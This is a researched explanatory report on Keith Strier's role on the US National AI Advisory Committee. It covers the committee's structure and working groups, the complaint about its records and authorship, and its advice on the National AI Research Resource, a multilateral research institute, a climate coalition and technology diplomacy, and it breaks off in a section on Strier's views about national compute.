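# Keith Strier on the US National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 to 2025

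## What was the National AI Advisory Committee, and what was Keith Strier's place on it?

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that the US Congress created to advise the President on artificial intelligence. Its founding members served from April 2022 to April 2025, under Joe Biden and then for three months under Donald Trump. One of them was Keith Strier, an executive at the chip designer NVIDIA and, from 2024, at its competitor AMD. His job was to help governments plan their AI infrastructure, which was also one of the many subjects on which the committee advised the US government. It is hard to establish how much of the committee's advice came from him, largely because of how the committee worked.

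### The law and the members

Congress set up the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode Trump's veto. Press accounts that he signed it are mistaken. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* provision, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the members, who advise the President and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal work on AI. The members must also report at least every three years to the President and ten committees of Congress. The first report was due by January 2022, before the Secretary had appointed anyone, and came out in May 2023.

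Congress listed thirteen subjects for the committee's advice. They include the country's competitiveness, the scale of its research investment, the state of the science, and the effects of AI on work. The list also covers whether the federal AI strategy is working and whether its budget is well balanced, along with ethics, safety, legal accountability, regional opportunity, and cooperation with "strategic allies" on research and standards.

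The committee could only make recommendations on these matters. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *NAIAC Charter* (2024), the latest version of its operating rules, it functions "solely as an advisory body". It had no grants to award and no authority over any agency. Its members were unpaid. It had a budget of about $750,000 a year and the equivalent of two full-time staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that administered it.

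The department called for nominations in September 2021 and closed the call on 25 October. In its Year 1 report, NAIAC (2023) reported 487 on-time nominations for both the committee and a subcommittee on law enforcement that Congress had also ordered. Candidates went through a security and conflict-of-interest review, filed a financial disclosure and certified that they were not registered lobbyists or foreign agents. The department announced the 27 members on 14 April 2022. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists their employers. Twelve worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, seven for universities, and eight for nonprofits, a labour federation and a software trade association. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2022) gave them three-year terms, with a second term possible at the Secretary's discretion,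 and scheduled the first meeting for 4 May.

### Strier's career and his posts

Before joining NVIDIA, Strier was Global AI Leader at the consulting firm EY and a managing partner for digital innovation at Deloitte. At NVIDIA he was Vice President for Worldwide AI Initiatives and led AI Nations, the company's programme of AI partnerships with governments. His biography in the Year 1 report also lists him as founding co-chair of a task force on AI computing at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

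*Compute* means the specialised processors, data centres and software needed to train and run AI systems. *Sovereign AI* means a country's ability to build and run AI on infrastructure it controls. A government that wants sovereign AI needs compute, and in these years that usually meant buying NVIDIA's processors. AMD sells competing ones. Strier kept his committee seat when he changed companies, and NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* page later listed him as AMD's Senior Vice President of Global AI Markets.

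Working groups of committee members did the detailed work, each drafting proposals on one theme. MeriTalk reported that Miriam Vogel, who chaired the committee and headed the nonprofit EqualAI, announced five groups at the first meeting. Each member joined two, and Strier joined the U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness group and the International Cooperation group.

The competitiveness group's name is a little misleading, because its remit was mostly administrative. It covered how the White House AI office operated, how agencies should coordinate, and which existing laws were obstacles. Its chair was Yll Bajraktari, head of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. The statutory duty on competitiveness and research investment went to another group, Leadership in Research and Development. Strier did not sit on that group, and the Year 1 report placed its recommendation for a shared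 national AI research facility under the research theme.

Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation was the first chair of the International Cooperation group. She resigned from the committee in October 2022 to take a position in the Commerce Department, and Strier succeeded her. The Year 1 report does not give a date for the handover, but by its publication in May 2023 he was chairing a group of ten, including himself. A footnote on Baird in the report shows that Strier chaired the group only for the later part of the first year, though some biographies call him its chair for that year without qualification.

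He did not keep the post to the end. The committee redrew its working groups in its second year, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two Insights Report* (2024). By late 2024 the successor group was called International Collaboration. Its chairs were Victoria Espinel, who led the software trade association BSA, and Navrina Singh, the founder of an AI governance company. Strier was one of its three ordinary members and served on no other group. His change of role was part of a general reshuffle. Ayanna Howard and Ashley Llorens, who had jointly led the research group in the first year, also finished as ordinary members of other groups.

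### How a draft became advice

Members of a working group usually took briefings, collected evidence and wrote the first draft. They could not send it to the White House themselves. Under the charter, the full committee first had to deliberate and agree on any recommendation, and it could act only with a quorum, normally a simple majority of the members who had no conflict of interest in the matter.

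The committee deliberated at public meetings, holding three in the first year and nearly one a month after the reorganisation. At a typical meeting, in February 2024, the working groups gave updates, and the committee then debated and voted on draft recommendations from the law enforcement subcommittee, according to the minutes (NAIAC, 2024). Drafts could change at this stage. That July, the committee passed the recommendations in a paper on police field tests of AI tools "with edits", and the agenda for 4 September scheduled a separate vote on the paper's findings (NAIAC, 2024). The version the committee adopted may therefore differ from the working group's proposal, even where the titles match.

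The committee's website sorted its papers into recommendations and "non-decisional" documents. NIST's *Archived Information* (2025) lists nineteen recommendations and fourteen non-decisional documents. In the recommendations, the committee asks the government to do something. The non-decisional documents are mostly findings, statements, records of panel discussions and explanatory notes. Two papers from October 2023 have the same title, about applying NIST's framework for managing AI risks in a way that respects rights, but one is a committee recommendation and the other is a non-decisional paper by the working group on that subject.

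The website files the Year 1 report under non-decisional documents, but it contains 24 recommended actions and NAIAC described it as "the consensus of the full Committee". That label can mislead readers into thinking the members never agreed on those actions.

### The complaint about records and authorship

NAIAC falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings and public access to the papers that members receive or produce. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit, accused NAIAC of breaking that law in its first year. CAIDP said that by mid-October 2022 the committee had not posted its meeting records or the public comments it had received, and that members had answered none of the more than twenty questions submitted for an open meeting.

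CAIDP also objected to the choice of who would draft the committee's reports. In July 2022, NIST had announced a noncompetitive contract for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that works mainly for the government. The institute's staff were to attend committee and working group meetings, compile the conclusions and "draft NAIAC reports that include the advice and recommendations". The committee would review and approve the drafts. In a letter of 28 October 2022, CAIDP asked NAIAC to justify the arrangement or have its members write the report themselves. It also asked for the missing documents to be posted, the public to be given a real chance to take part, and the law enforcement subcommittee to be set up.

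It requested a formal response by 11 November and records none. It does record that the comments for the October meeting, only four by NAIAC's count, went up on the website after the letter. Some of the other grievances lessened over time. The Secretary appointed the law enforcement subcommittee in April 2023, and NAIAC stated in its Year 1 report that agendas, video recordings and minutes of its public meetings were available online. There seems to have been no public answer about the contractor. In the report's acknowledgements, the committee thanked NIST and dozens of people by name but did not mention the institute.

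The charge of illegality comes from CAIDP, which had an interest in the matter because it had submitted comments and wanted them considered. The contract is the more lasting difficulty. It does not prove who wrote any given page, but it shows what NIST hired the institute to do, so a passage in the Year 1 report could have come from a member, from NIST's staff or from a contractor summarising a discussion.

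The record contains little evidence of Strier's individual contribution. Apart from an addendum of members' perspectives, NAIAC presented the Year 1 report as collective work that did not necessarily reflect each member's complete opinion. None of the nineteen recommendations has a person's name in its title. Recordings and minutes might show who argued for a draft, but by January 2025 NIST was asking people to email for any agendas or minutes missing from its archive. The tables of working groups are solid evidence of which groups Strier sat on and when he was in charge. They place him near the drafting of certain texts but do not show that he wrote them.

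The rules also required members who mentioned the committee when speaking in a personal capacity to say that the views were their own. A speech Strier gave as an NVIDIA executive is therefore good evidence of what he thought, but no evidence of what the committee had agreed.

### After April 2025

The founding members spent their last months preparing advice for the incoming administration. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) reports that in January 2025 they voted in public for ten priorities, including a national AI literacy campaign and more money for NIST's AI Safety Institute. By then, links to the members' biographies on the committee's web page led to the White House site instead. In March the committee voted to finalise the transition report, which was to go through NIST and the Commerce Secretary to the White House, according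 to Nextgov's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025). The terms of the 23 founding members still serving, including Strier, ended in April.

The government did not abolish the committee. NIST's *Request for Nominations for Members to Serve* (2025), published on 18 April 2025, treats NAIAC as an existing body of 9 to 35 members. The Commerce Department closed fourteen of its other advisory committees in February 2025 and lost four more that September, when Trump declined to renew them. A department or a president had chosen to create those committees, but NAIAC is based on an act of Congress, which also exempted it from the usual automatic expiry. The September 2026 copy of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* list does not mark NAIAC as "Terminated", and its current charter runs until September 2028.

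In September 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce added four people to the committee, including Aneesh Chopra, the first US Chief Technology Officer. Their terms last until September 2027, but if all four have stayed, they are still five short of the charter's minimum. The law enforcement subcommittee's listed terms ran out in March 2026. NIST has since invited nominations again in a bulletin, adding that new members might advise on topics in America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy.

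The committee shows little sign of activity in late 2026. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, last updated on 22 July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings, although the charter calls for at least two a year. Nominations are open. NIST no longer names the members there and asks people to write in for a list, so the page doesn't show whether the Secretary has filled any of the seats that Strier and his colleagues vacated.

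## What did the committee recommend on research computing and the National AI Research Resource?

The committee's main advice on research computing was that the government should build the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), following a plan another federal body had already written. The NAIRR would be a shared facility giving researchers outside the large technology companies access to compute, data and technical help. NAIAC endorsed the plan in May 2023, with a warning about the power of industry, and returned to the subject in some later papers.

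### The shortage of compute and the Task Force's plan

Training a large AI model can take thousands of specialised processors and a great deal of data. Large technology companies can pay for both, but most universities cannot. The fullest official account of this problem is the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). The Task Force argued that this "access divide" slowed individual projects, limited who entered the field and which ideas they tried, and thereby contributed to bias in AI systems. It expected wider access to help with auditing, testing and AI safety, among other things.

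Congress had ordered the plan in the same 2020 act that created NAIAC. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, and the White House science office launched the Task Force in June 2021. Its twelve members came in equal numbers from academia, government and private organisations. They held eleven public meetings, heard from 65 experts and published their final report in January 2023.

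The Task Force wanted the NAIRR to serve researchers and students at American universities, nonprofits, startups and small businesses. Large companies could supply the resource but were not among its intended users. Everyone would enter through a single online portal, with one zone for open science and a more secure one for legally protected data.

One federal agency would be the NAIRR's administrative home, and a steering committee of officials from the agencies involved in AI research would set its direction. An office inside the home agency would fund and oversee an independent "Operating Entity" to do the daily work, with advice from a committee of users and from boards on science, technology and ethics. Federal agencies would hold funding competitions to choose outside providers of computing, data and training services, so the Operating Entity would not run all the machines itself.

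The computing would be a mix of ordinary servers, supercomputers and cloud services. The Task Force wanted it to have both *capacity*, the ability to support many users, and *capability*, the ability to train very demanding models. Both require time on the same processors, so somebody has to decide how to divide it. A machine that thousands of students share for coursework has little room left for one team's large model.

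The work would proceed in four phases:

1. Congress authorises and funds the NAIRR, and the home agency selects the Operating Entity.
2. The Operating Entity builds the portal, and agencies choose the resource providers.
3. Researchers get a first working service, with user support, several computing providers, and a system for allocating time and publishing data.
4. The NAIRR settles into regular operation and changes with demand.

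The Task Force also suggested an optional pilot alongside these phases so that researchers would not have to wait for the full system. The government later adopted this option.

The Task Force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources, in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years. The Operating Entity would need $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation would cost another $5 million a year. These running costs add up to between $360 million and $420 million over six years, which brings the total slightly above the rounded $2.6 billion.

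The government would buy in rounds because AI processors go out of date quickly. If it spent everything in the first year, researchers would be using old equipment by the sixth. Under the Task Force's schedule, each round of resources would last six years, so three generations would be in use at once from the fifth year, and agencies would retire the oldest as they added the next.

### NAIAC's advice of May 2023

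Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, and Ashley Llorens of Microsoft Research led the research and development group, which handled this subject and did not include Strier. In its Year 1 report, NAIAC advised the White House to implement the Task Force's roadmap "in close collaboration with Congress" and identified steps that agencies could take while Congress worked on a law to authorise and fund the NAIRR.

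The committee supported the Task Force's plan because the Task Force had consulted widely and produced a detailed and feasible proposal. It wrote that there was "no perfect design" and that other plans would have their own advantages and drawbacks. It did not make its own estimate of the cost or suggest a different way of governing the resource.

NAIAC put most weight on who would supply the NAIRR. It thought a resource that depended on only a few providers of data or compute, or served only a few select users, would fail to deliver "transformative benefits". It cautioned against "further centralization of power within industry" in building a national AI cloud. It backed the Task Force's "distributed and rotational resourcing model" in "the strongest terms", as a way to create a real alternative to the existing AI landscape. *Distributed* means that several providers supply the resource at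 once, and *rotational* seems to refer to the two-year rounds, which would give new suppliers a regular chance to enter.

NAIAC did not explain its reasoning at length, but the concern is easy to infer. The NAIRR was a response to the advantage that a few companies had over everyone else. If the government had signed one very large contract with one or two cloud companies, researchers would have got their computing time, but public money would have gone to firms that were already ahead. Academics would also have built their work around those firms' systems. Switching later would have been expensive, and the companies could have used that to negotiate higher prices.

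The government could instead own the machines. Renting cloud time is fast because the data centres already exist, and the customer can move to newer processors when the company installs them, but the fees continue for as long as the research does. A public machine can be cheaper for work that keeps it busy around the clock, and the government can decide who uses it and under what rules for sensitive data. However, the government has to pay for the machine up front, wait for construction, hire specialist staff and replace the equipment when it ages. A public supercomputer for AI also still needs processors from NVIDIA, AMD or another designer, so owning it mainly reduces reliance on the cloud companies.

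The Task Force's mixture was a compromise between the two. NAIAC did not compare their costs or say what share each should have, so its advice does not settle whether to favor public supercomputers or cloud credits. It does rule out a NAIRR that relies on a single supplier. That position is more pointed because Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell cloud computing, each had an executive on the committee, and Microsoft's executive co-led the research group.

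In a separate recommendation, NAIAC asked for more research on AI systems in their social, political and economic setting, and wanted the NAIRR to supply computing, data and tools for it. It also wanted the relevant research reports to include a section on risks, ways of reducing them and alternative approaches.

### The proposed observatory

The research chapter of the Year 1 report also includes NAIAC's own proposal for an AI Research and Innovation Observatory. The proposal was a response to what NAIAC described as poor government data on federal spending on AI research, agencies' use of AI and AI's harm to the environment. The data was poor partly because agencies may never report some work as AI research, for instance when a climate project develops an AI model along the way.

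The observatory would have three functions, which NAIAC called measure, analyze and inform. It would first set common labels for agencies to use when reporting their AI projects and budgets, and it would track research in universities, companies and other countries. Its staff would use these data to find areas that were growing in importance or getting too little attention, and to work out which kinds of government support had led to progress. They would report to officials and the public at least once every three years.

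NAIAC also wanted the observatory to have "sandboxes", test environments where researchers could try new systems on real or simulated data under different regulatory requirements. It suggested that NSF or the NAIRR itself could house the observatory, but did not name a budget. NAIAC acknowledged that others already did similar work, including Stanford University with its annual AI Index, but argued that a federal body would have more authority and a broader view.

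The proposal has one connection to Strier's work. In discussing AI's environmental impact, NAIAC cited a report from the OECD, where Strier had helped lead a task force on AI computing. This is weak evidence that he had any part in the proposal, since any member or staff writer could have found the published report.

### Research access in the later papers

In the second-year reshuffle, a new group that NIST listed as AI Futures took on questions of AI and science. Llorens moved to the group and contributed to its main paper on the subject, along with others including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services.

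That paper, NAIAC's *Harnessing AI for Scientific Progress* (2024), is the committee's most substantial later work on research computing. The group had held briefings with scientists in September 2023 and February 2024. The paper's point that building and using AI models can be too expensive even for large institutions came from one of the speakers, Rachel Mandelbaum of Carnegie Mellon University. NAIAC recommended sustained funding of AI in science, mainly to train researchers, and an assessment of what scientific infrastructure the country needed in addition to the NAIRR.

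In its second request, NAIAC asked NSF, the White House science office and the National Academies to study the needs of different sciences and propose a plan. It did not request a particular amount of compute. Biologists and astrophysicists may both want processors, but they also need specialised models, data and equipment. NAIAC gave the example of "self-driving" laboratories, which combine AI with automated experiments and need more than extra computing time. The paper lists Strier as a committee member but not as one of its six contributors.

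The same group drew on another briefing, held in April 2024, for NAIAC's findings paper *Enhancing AI's Positive Impact on Science and Medicine* (2024).

Both recommendations in NAIAC's *Generative AI Away from the Frontier* (2023) concern risk. The committee wanted companies to extend their voluntary safety commitments to systems less advanced than the newest ones, and it wanted the government to work with outside groups to assess systems that anyone can obtain. The paper is not evidence of a position on who should get compute, though its title could suggest help for researchers who lack the resources of the leading laboratories. Its phrase "constrained access" refers to access to a finished model.

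The committee last addressed the NAIRR, briefly, in its January 2025 draft for Trump. The draft listed AI in science among ten priorities and proposed a strategy to review and coordinate research funding across the agencies (NAIAC, 2025). In the supporting text, the committee recommended "extending and further funding" programmes such as the NAIRR pilot, which had been running for a year. The draft did not include the observatory among its proposed solutions, though the review of agencies' AI investments would have served some of the same purposes.

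### The pilot, and how much credit NAIAC can take

Biden ordered the NAIRR pilot in his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, five months after the Year 1 report, and NSF launched it in January 2024. In its Year Two report, NAIAC listed the order under "Adoptions to Date", next to its recommendation on the NAIRR. The committee later described the pilot as a success to build on.

Biden's order came after NAIAC's report, but it called for a pilot "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force" and, in the passage that NAIAC itself quoted, did not mention NAIAC. The Task Force had proposed a pilot in January 2023, four months before NAIAC reported. The White House science office had been jointly responsible for setting up the Task Force, so the administration hardly needed NAIAC to tell it about the plan. NAIAC's support may have helped by showing that executives, academics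 and a labour federation could agree on the idea, but there is no direct evidence that it changed the decision. The observatory would have been a better test of the committee's influence, because NAIAC had proposed it itself, but it is missing from the list of adoptions.

For the pilot, NSF brought together resources that agencies and companies already had. When NSF later called for bids to run a permanent operations centre, it counted more than 400 research teams, 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*, a notice on the research website CPS-VO. By September 2026, NSF reported over 800 research projects and thousands of students and other users. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center (Bruch, 2026), gave a total of about 900 research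 teams and educators in all fifty states. These totals count different things, so they show growth but not its exact rate.

NVIDIA was one of the companies involved, and some researchers in the pilot used its computing service, DGX Cloud. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes an NSF grant to give them technical support. Company resources still cost the public something, because somebody has to set up the systems and help people use them. NSF counted its private partners in the September announcement but did not put a value on what each had given, so the announcement can't be used to compare NVIDIA's contribution with AMD's.

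The pilot, with its long list of partners, looks like the distributed model that NAIAC wanted. It also relies on voluntary contributions from companies, including some whose power worried the committee, and those companies can give less next year. The Task Force had intended the NAIRR to rely on regular federal purchases.

### Legislation, the operations centre and current policy

In July 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would have established the NAIRR permanently in law. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and sponsors introduced a new version in the House that March. Meanwhile, NSF went ahead with the NAIRR under its existing powers.

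The pilot continued after Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House called freely available AI models essential for academic research. It also supported using the pilot to widen access to companies' computing, and setting up a "lean" permanent operation to run the NAIRR. Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, and NSF is now making it permanent.

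On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would lead the new NAIRR Operations Center, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre will coordinate the providers, run a national portal, train and support users, and take over suitable functions from the pilot. This is close to the job the Task Force had designed for its Operating Entity. The two institutions also run large computers, and NSF expects a new public supercomputing facility, led by the Texas centre, to be an important part of the NAIRR. The NAIRR should therefore combine public machines with company resources, much as the Task Force proposed.

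NSF's award is worth $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, according to Bruch. The Task Force had estimated at least $55 million a year for the same kind of work, nearly eight times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because the centre is starting small and NSF may give it more duties later if funds allow. But the award pays for coordination, not for the resources themselves, on which the Task Force wanted to spend $2.25 billion.

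Some money for computing is coming through other programmes. In August 2026 NSF launched a $100 million scheme for regional AI infrastructure, starting with ten hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). NSF will encourage the hubs to connect with national AI resources, and the operations centre will coordinate with them.

More money is going to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Energy Department is putting $5 billion into it (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*), almost twice the Task Force's budget for the whole NAIRR. The operations centre's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, has described the centre as aligned with the mission because it gives the wider research community access to computing and data.

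NAIAC asked in January 2025 for the pilot to continue, and it has. Again it is hard to credit the committee, because NSF attributed the operations centre to the demand that the pilot had revealed, and neither its announcement nor the San Diego centre's mentions NAIAC.

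## What did the working group that Strier chaired propose?

The International Cooperation group, which Strier was chairing when the Year 1 report came out in May 2023, was assigned to look for ways to align AI policy and standards with America's allies and to reduce barriers to trade. It did not deal with the NAIRR. The report's chapter on international cooperation contains five recommendations: wider alliances, promotion of an American risk framework abroad, a coalition on AI and the climate, more money for the State Department's technology diplomats, and a research institute shared with allied countries. The committee did not ask the government to build or buy compute in any of them, though the background to them mentions compute several times.

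### Alliances and the risk framework

NAIAC started its argument from a speech by Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, who had said that the United States and its partners had to remain the leading innovators and standard setters if new technology was to respect democratic values. NAIAC added, more practically, that cooperation on AI could help countries with other differences find common ground, and so improve relations more widely.

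The US already had a Trade and Technology Council with the EU, an AI initiative with India and joint research grants with Australia. NAIAC wanted more alliances, "in every hemisphere". It suggested treaties for building and sharing AI systems in the public interest, and an accord or summits, particularly with the Global South and the Asia-Pacific. It also wanted the US to bring together governments' technology leaders and keep supporting bodies such as the OECD and the G7. It did not put an agency in charge, estimate a cost or say which countries should come first.

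This makes it hard to tell whether the government followed the advice. In its Year Two report of May 2024, NAIAC grouped four of the five international recommendations, all but the climate coalition, in a single entry on its list of adopted recommendations. Its example of a White House response was a passage in Biden's AI order in which he told the Secretary of State and others to lead work on an international framework for AI, partly by encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made. That fits the advice on alliances, but almost any active foreign policy on AI would fit it too.

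In its second, more specific recommendation, NAIAC asked the administration to fund NIST, working with the State Department, to translate its AI Risk Management Framework, run workshops at international institutions and give foreign governments technical help. It did not say how much funding this would need. NIST had published the framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system, in January 2023. Other governments were writing their own rules, and the EU was close to passing a law. If every country describes and measures risk differently, a company has to repeat much of the same work in each market.

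NAIAC hoped the framework would become a "common language" for AI risk, and pointed to NIST's earlier success in spreading its Cybersecurity Framework abroad. It also openly cited a commercial benefit, that companies from the US and like-minded democracies would find it easier to comply with future regulations. This is the closest the chapter comes to the group's remit on trade. The benefit is limited because a company can fully follow a voluntary American guide and still break a European law.

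NAIAC's claim to have influenced policy on the framework mostly concerns domestic use. The committee reported that Biden's order called for several federal agencies to adopt the framework, but that addressed a separate recommendation by another working group. The passage the committee quoted on international cooperation does not mention the framework.

### The climate coalition

The climate proposal begins with a weakness of climate models, which work well for the planet as a whole but poorly for local effects. A city planning its flood defences needs predictions for its own river, but a model divides the atmosphere into boxes and cannot show anything smaller than a box. Halving the width of the boxes takes roughly eight times as much computing, because the model needs four times as many boxes and shorter time steps.

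NAIAC thought Earth-scale digital twins, detailed computer simulations of the planet that use "massive computational power", could help governments monitor the planet's health, protect transport and supply chains, and reduce the damage from extreme weather. It acknowledged that training and running such large AI systems uses a lot of electricity and water, so it wanted research on more sustainable computing and data centres. Laboratories in different countries were making progress on both subjects, but mostly separately.

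NAIAC proposed a US-based coalition of countries. The Commerce Department would set it up through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), its weather forecasting agency, together with the State Department. The recommendation is a single sentence with no budget, first project or list of members. NAIAC did not say whether the coalition would own computers or only help researchers share their work.

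The proposal overlapped with the business of Strier's employer, NVIDIA, in both its subject and its proposed lead agency. In November 2021, NVIDIA had announced plans for Earth-2, a supercomputer that would run a digital twin of the planet. A year later, NVIDIA and the defence company Lockheed Martin announced that they were building a digital twin of Earth observation data for NOAA, the agency that NAIAC wanted to lead the coalition.

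The overlap does not establish a motive, or even that Strier suggested the idea. Digital twins of the Earth were a well-known research subject, and the EU had a programme to build one. The group also included executives from Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud services can run such simulations.

NAIAC listed the coalition as adopted and matched it to a different kind of project. Biden had told the Energy Secretary and others to expand partnerships, including with allies, that would use the Energy Department's computers to build AI models for science, energy and national security. The subject is similar, since these partnerships could help communities prepare for climate risks. But Biden gave the work to another department, and his instructions in that passage don't establish a coalition of countries or mention NOAA. The passage is better evidence that the White House shared the committee's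 interest in AI and climate than that it adopted the proposal.

### Money for technology diplomacy

Blinken had recently created two offices at the State Department. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which opened in April 2022, handled international cybersecurity, communications policy and digital freedom. The Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology followed in January 2023 and covered AI, biotechnology, advanced computing and quantum technology.

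NAIAC thought both needed more staff and the money to hire outside experts. It wanted the department to reward career diplomats who worked on technology, so that choosing the subject would not hurt their chances of promotion. It also wanted dedicated technology officers at US missions abroad to inform policy, look out for new technology and strengthen American diplomacy. The offices would also "showcase American AI innovations".

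The White House would have to ask for the money and Congress would have to approve it. Congress had already directed the department to give the bureau the full amount the administration requested for 2023, and had added money for technology training. NAIAC urgently called for more funding but did not say how much. The recommendation's title covers both offices, but its request for additional funds mentions only the bureau.

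The part of Biden's order that NAIAC later cited gives the Secretary of State more duties in AI diplomacy but provides no money for them.

### The Multilateral AI Research Institute

The most developed of the five proposals is the Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI). NAIAC wanted allied countries to do AI research together to combine their strengths and train new researchers, and because it expected joint research to help democracies set the rules for AI.

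The institute would have at least one physical centre in the US, and researchers elsewhere could take part remotely. It would also connect research institutes around the world with national laboratories and universities in a "federated network". In such a federation, existing institutions keep their own staff and buildings but work on a shared programme. A federation is cheaper and quicker to set up than one large international laboratory, though the institute has less control over what its members do.

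NAIAC suggested nine founding countries for the institute: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. All nine are rich US allies, and they include every other member of the G7. The institute would also collaborate with the EU, and emerging economies would take part through a separate mechanism still to be designed. India is not on the list, although elsewhere in the chapter NAIAC praised India's AI initiative with the US. The list only gave examples, so the omission does not mean that NAIAC wanted to exclude India.

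As the lead agency, NSF would staff the institute, set up the centre and lead work on a research agenda. The State Department would handle diplomacy, and the Energy Department would help with research questions. NSF could start under its existing powers, but NAIAC also wanted Congress to authorise MAIRI and give it at least $60 million over five years.

That is $12 million a year. The Task Force's plan for the NAIRR would have cost about $433 million a year, or 36 times as much, for a total of $2.6 billion over six years. Most of the NAIRR money was for computing, data and training resources, while NAIAC wanted the $60 million to establish and run an institute whose members would pool their own resources. The $60 million was a minimum, but it would not have left much for compute once NSF had paid for the staff and the physical centre.

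MAIRI would still have been larger than some existing arrangements. The US contributed $1.8 million and Australia $2.3 million to the joint grants that NAIAC cited as a precedent. NAIAC did not say what the other countries would pay, who would own the results, or how much influence the partners would have over the agenda, which an American agency would take the lead in developing.

NAIAC cited two earlier sources for the idea, a paper from Stanford University and the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal body that finished its work in 2021. Yll Bajraktari, a member of Strier's group, had been that commission's executive director. If one member brought MAIRI to the group, Bajraktari is a more obvious candidate than Strier.

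NAIAC included MAIRI in its combined entry on international adoptions. However, the text it quoted in response concerns a framework for managing AI and voluntary commitments by companies, neither of which would create a research institute.

### Where compute comes in

Apart from the digital twins, compute appears mainly in the chapter's survey of other countries' policies. NAIAC said that recent advances in generative AI had made governments keener both to regulate the technology and to "invest and scale domestic capabilities". It cited Britain's *Future of Compute* study as one example, describing it as a way to measure the country's capacity and guide future investment. It added that some governments emphasised ethics and trust in their AI policy, while others focused more on economic growth and sovereignty.

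This part of the chapter seems closest to Strier's job at NVIDIA, but Britain's study was public, and any member of the group could have suggested it. "Domestic capabilities" could mean skilled people, data and local companies as well as processors.

NAIAC did not turn the survey into advice. Its five recommendations do not include having the US measure its own capacity, as Britain had, or having allies share their supercomputers. The chapter also omits the export controls that the US imposed on advanced AI processors in October 2022. These limited what NVIDIA could sell to China and were probably the most important American policy on other countries' access to compute. The chapter is therefore weak evidence that Strier used the group to promote national computing programmes, though he may have argued for them there.

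### The recommendation on emerging economies

A few months later, the committee developed its Year 1 suggestion of summits with the Global South in a short recommendation called "International Emerging Economies". According to NAIAC's summary, the recommendation asked the federal government to ensure that international AI summits include representatives of emerging economies, or to approach those countries directly if that was not possible. The reason was that the US needed to understand the particular problems and opportunities that AI created for those countries. The summary does not mention compute or any other help with building AI systems.

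The paper is dated August 2023, but the working group finished it in July, when Strier was no longer in charge. In June, NIST had announced new working groups, including one for international collaboration, in *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. In a podcast dated 20 July, Washington AI Network's *AI Summer Download Featuring Victoria Espinel and Kellee Wicker* (2023), Victoria Espinel described the international group as one "that I chair" and said it had finalised the recommendation the day before. NIST had announced a full committee meeting for 19 July in *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee July Updates* (2023).

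Strier succeeded Baird in October 2022 at the earliest, so he was chair for less than ten months. The recommendation came from Espinel's group. Strier was later an ordinary member of that group and may have contributed, but Espinel did not mention him, and it is not clear who wrote the draft or presented it to the committee.

Its effect is uncertain too. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all took part in Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, as NAIAC had wanted, but Britain chose the guests as host.

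In February 2024 the working group planned a paper on "capacity building in emerging economies", according to NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), along with others on standards, police use of AI and humanitarian organisations. It also organised a panel on Latin America and the Caribbean at that month's meeting, which Strier attended. The speakers told the committee that Europe and China had recently made significant investments in the region, and suggested that the US expand its support for the region's growing AI capabilities.

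## What did Strier argue about national computing capacity, and did he argue it on the committee?

Strier mainly argued in public that governments were writing AI strategies without knowing how much compute they had or how much those strategies would need. He did so mostly through the OECD, where he led an expert group on the subject before and during his time on NAIAC. There is little sign that he made this argument on the committee, and the one remark of his found in NAIAC's minutes was about American technology diplomacy.

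### Three questions for a government

The OECD created its expert group on AI compute in late 2020, with Strier as founding chair. In *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, a signed note on the group's plans, he listed three questions that a government should be able to answer: how much AI compute the country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough for the national AI strategy. He told VentureBeat in early 2021 that a president or prime minister who could not answer them could not know whether the country was making the right investments.

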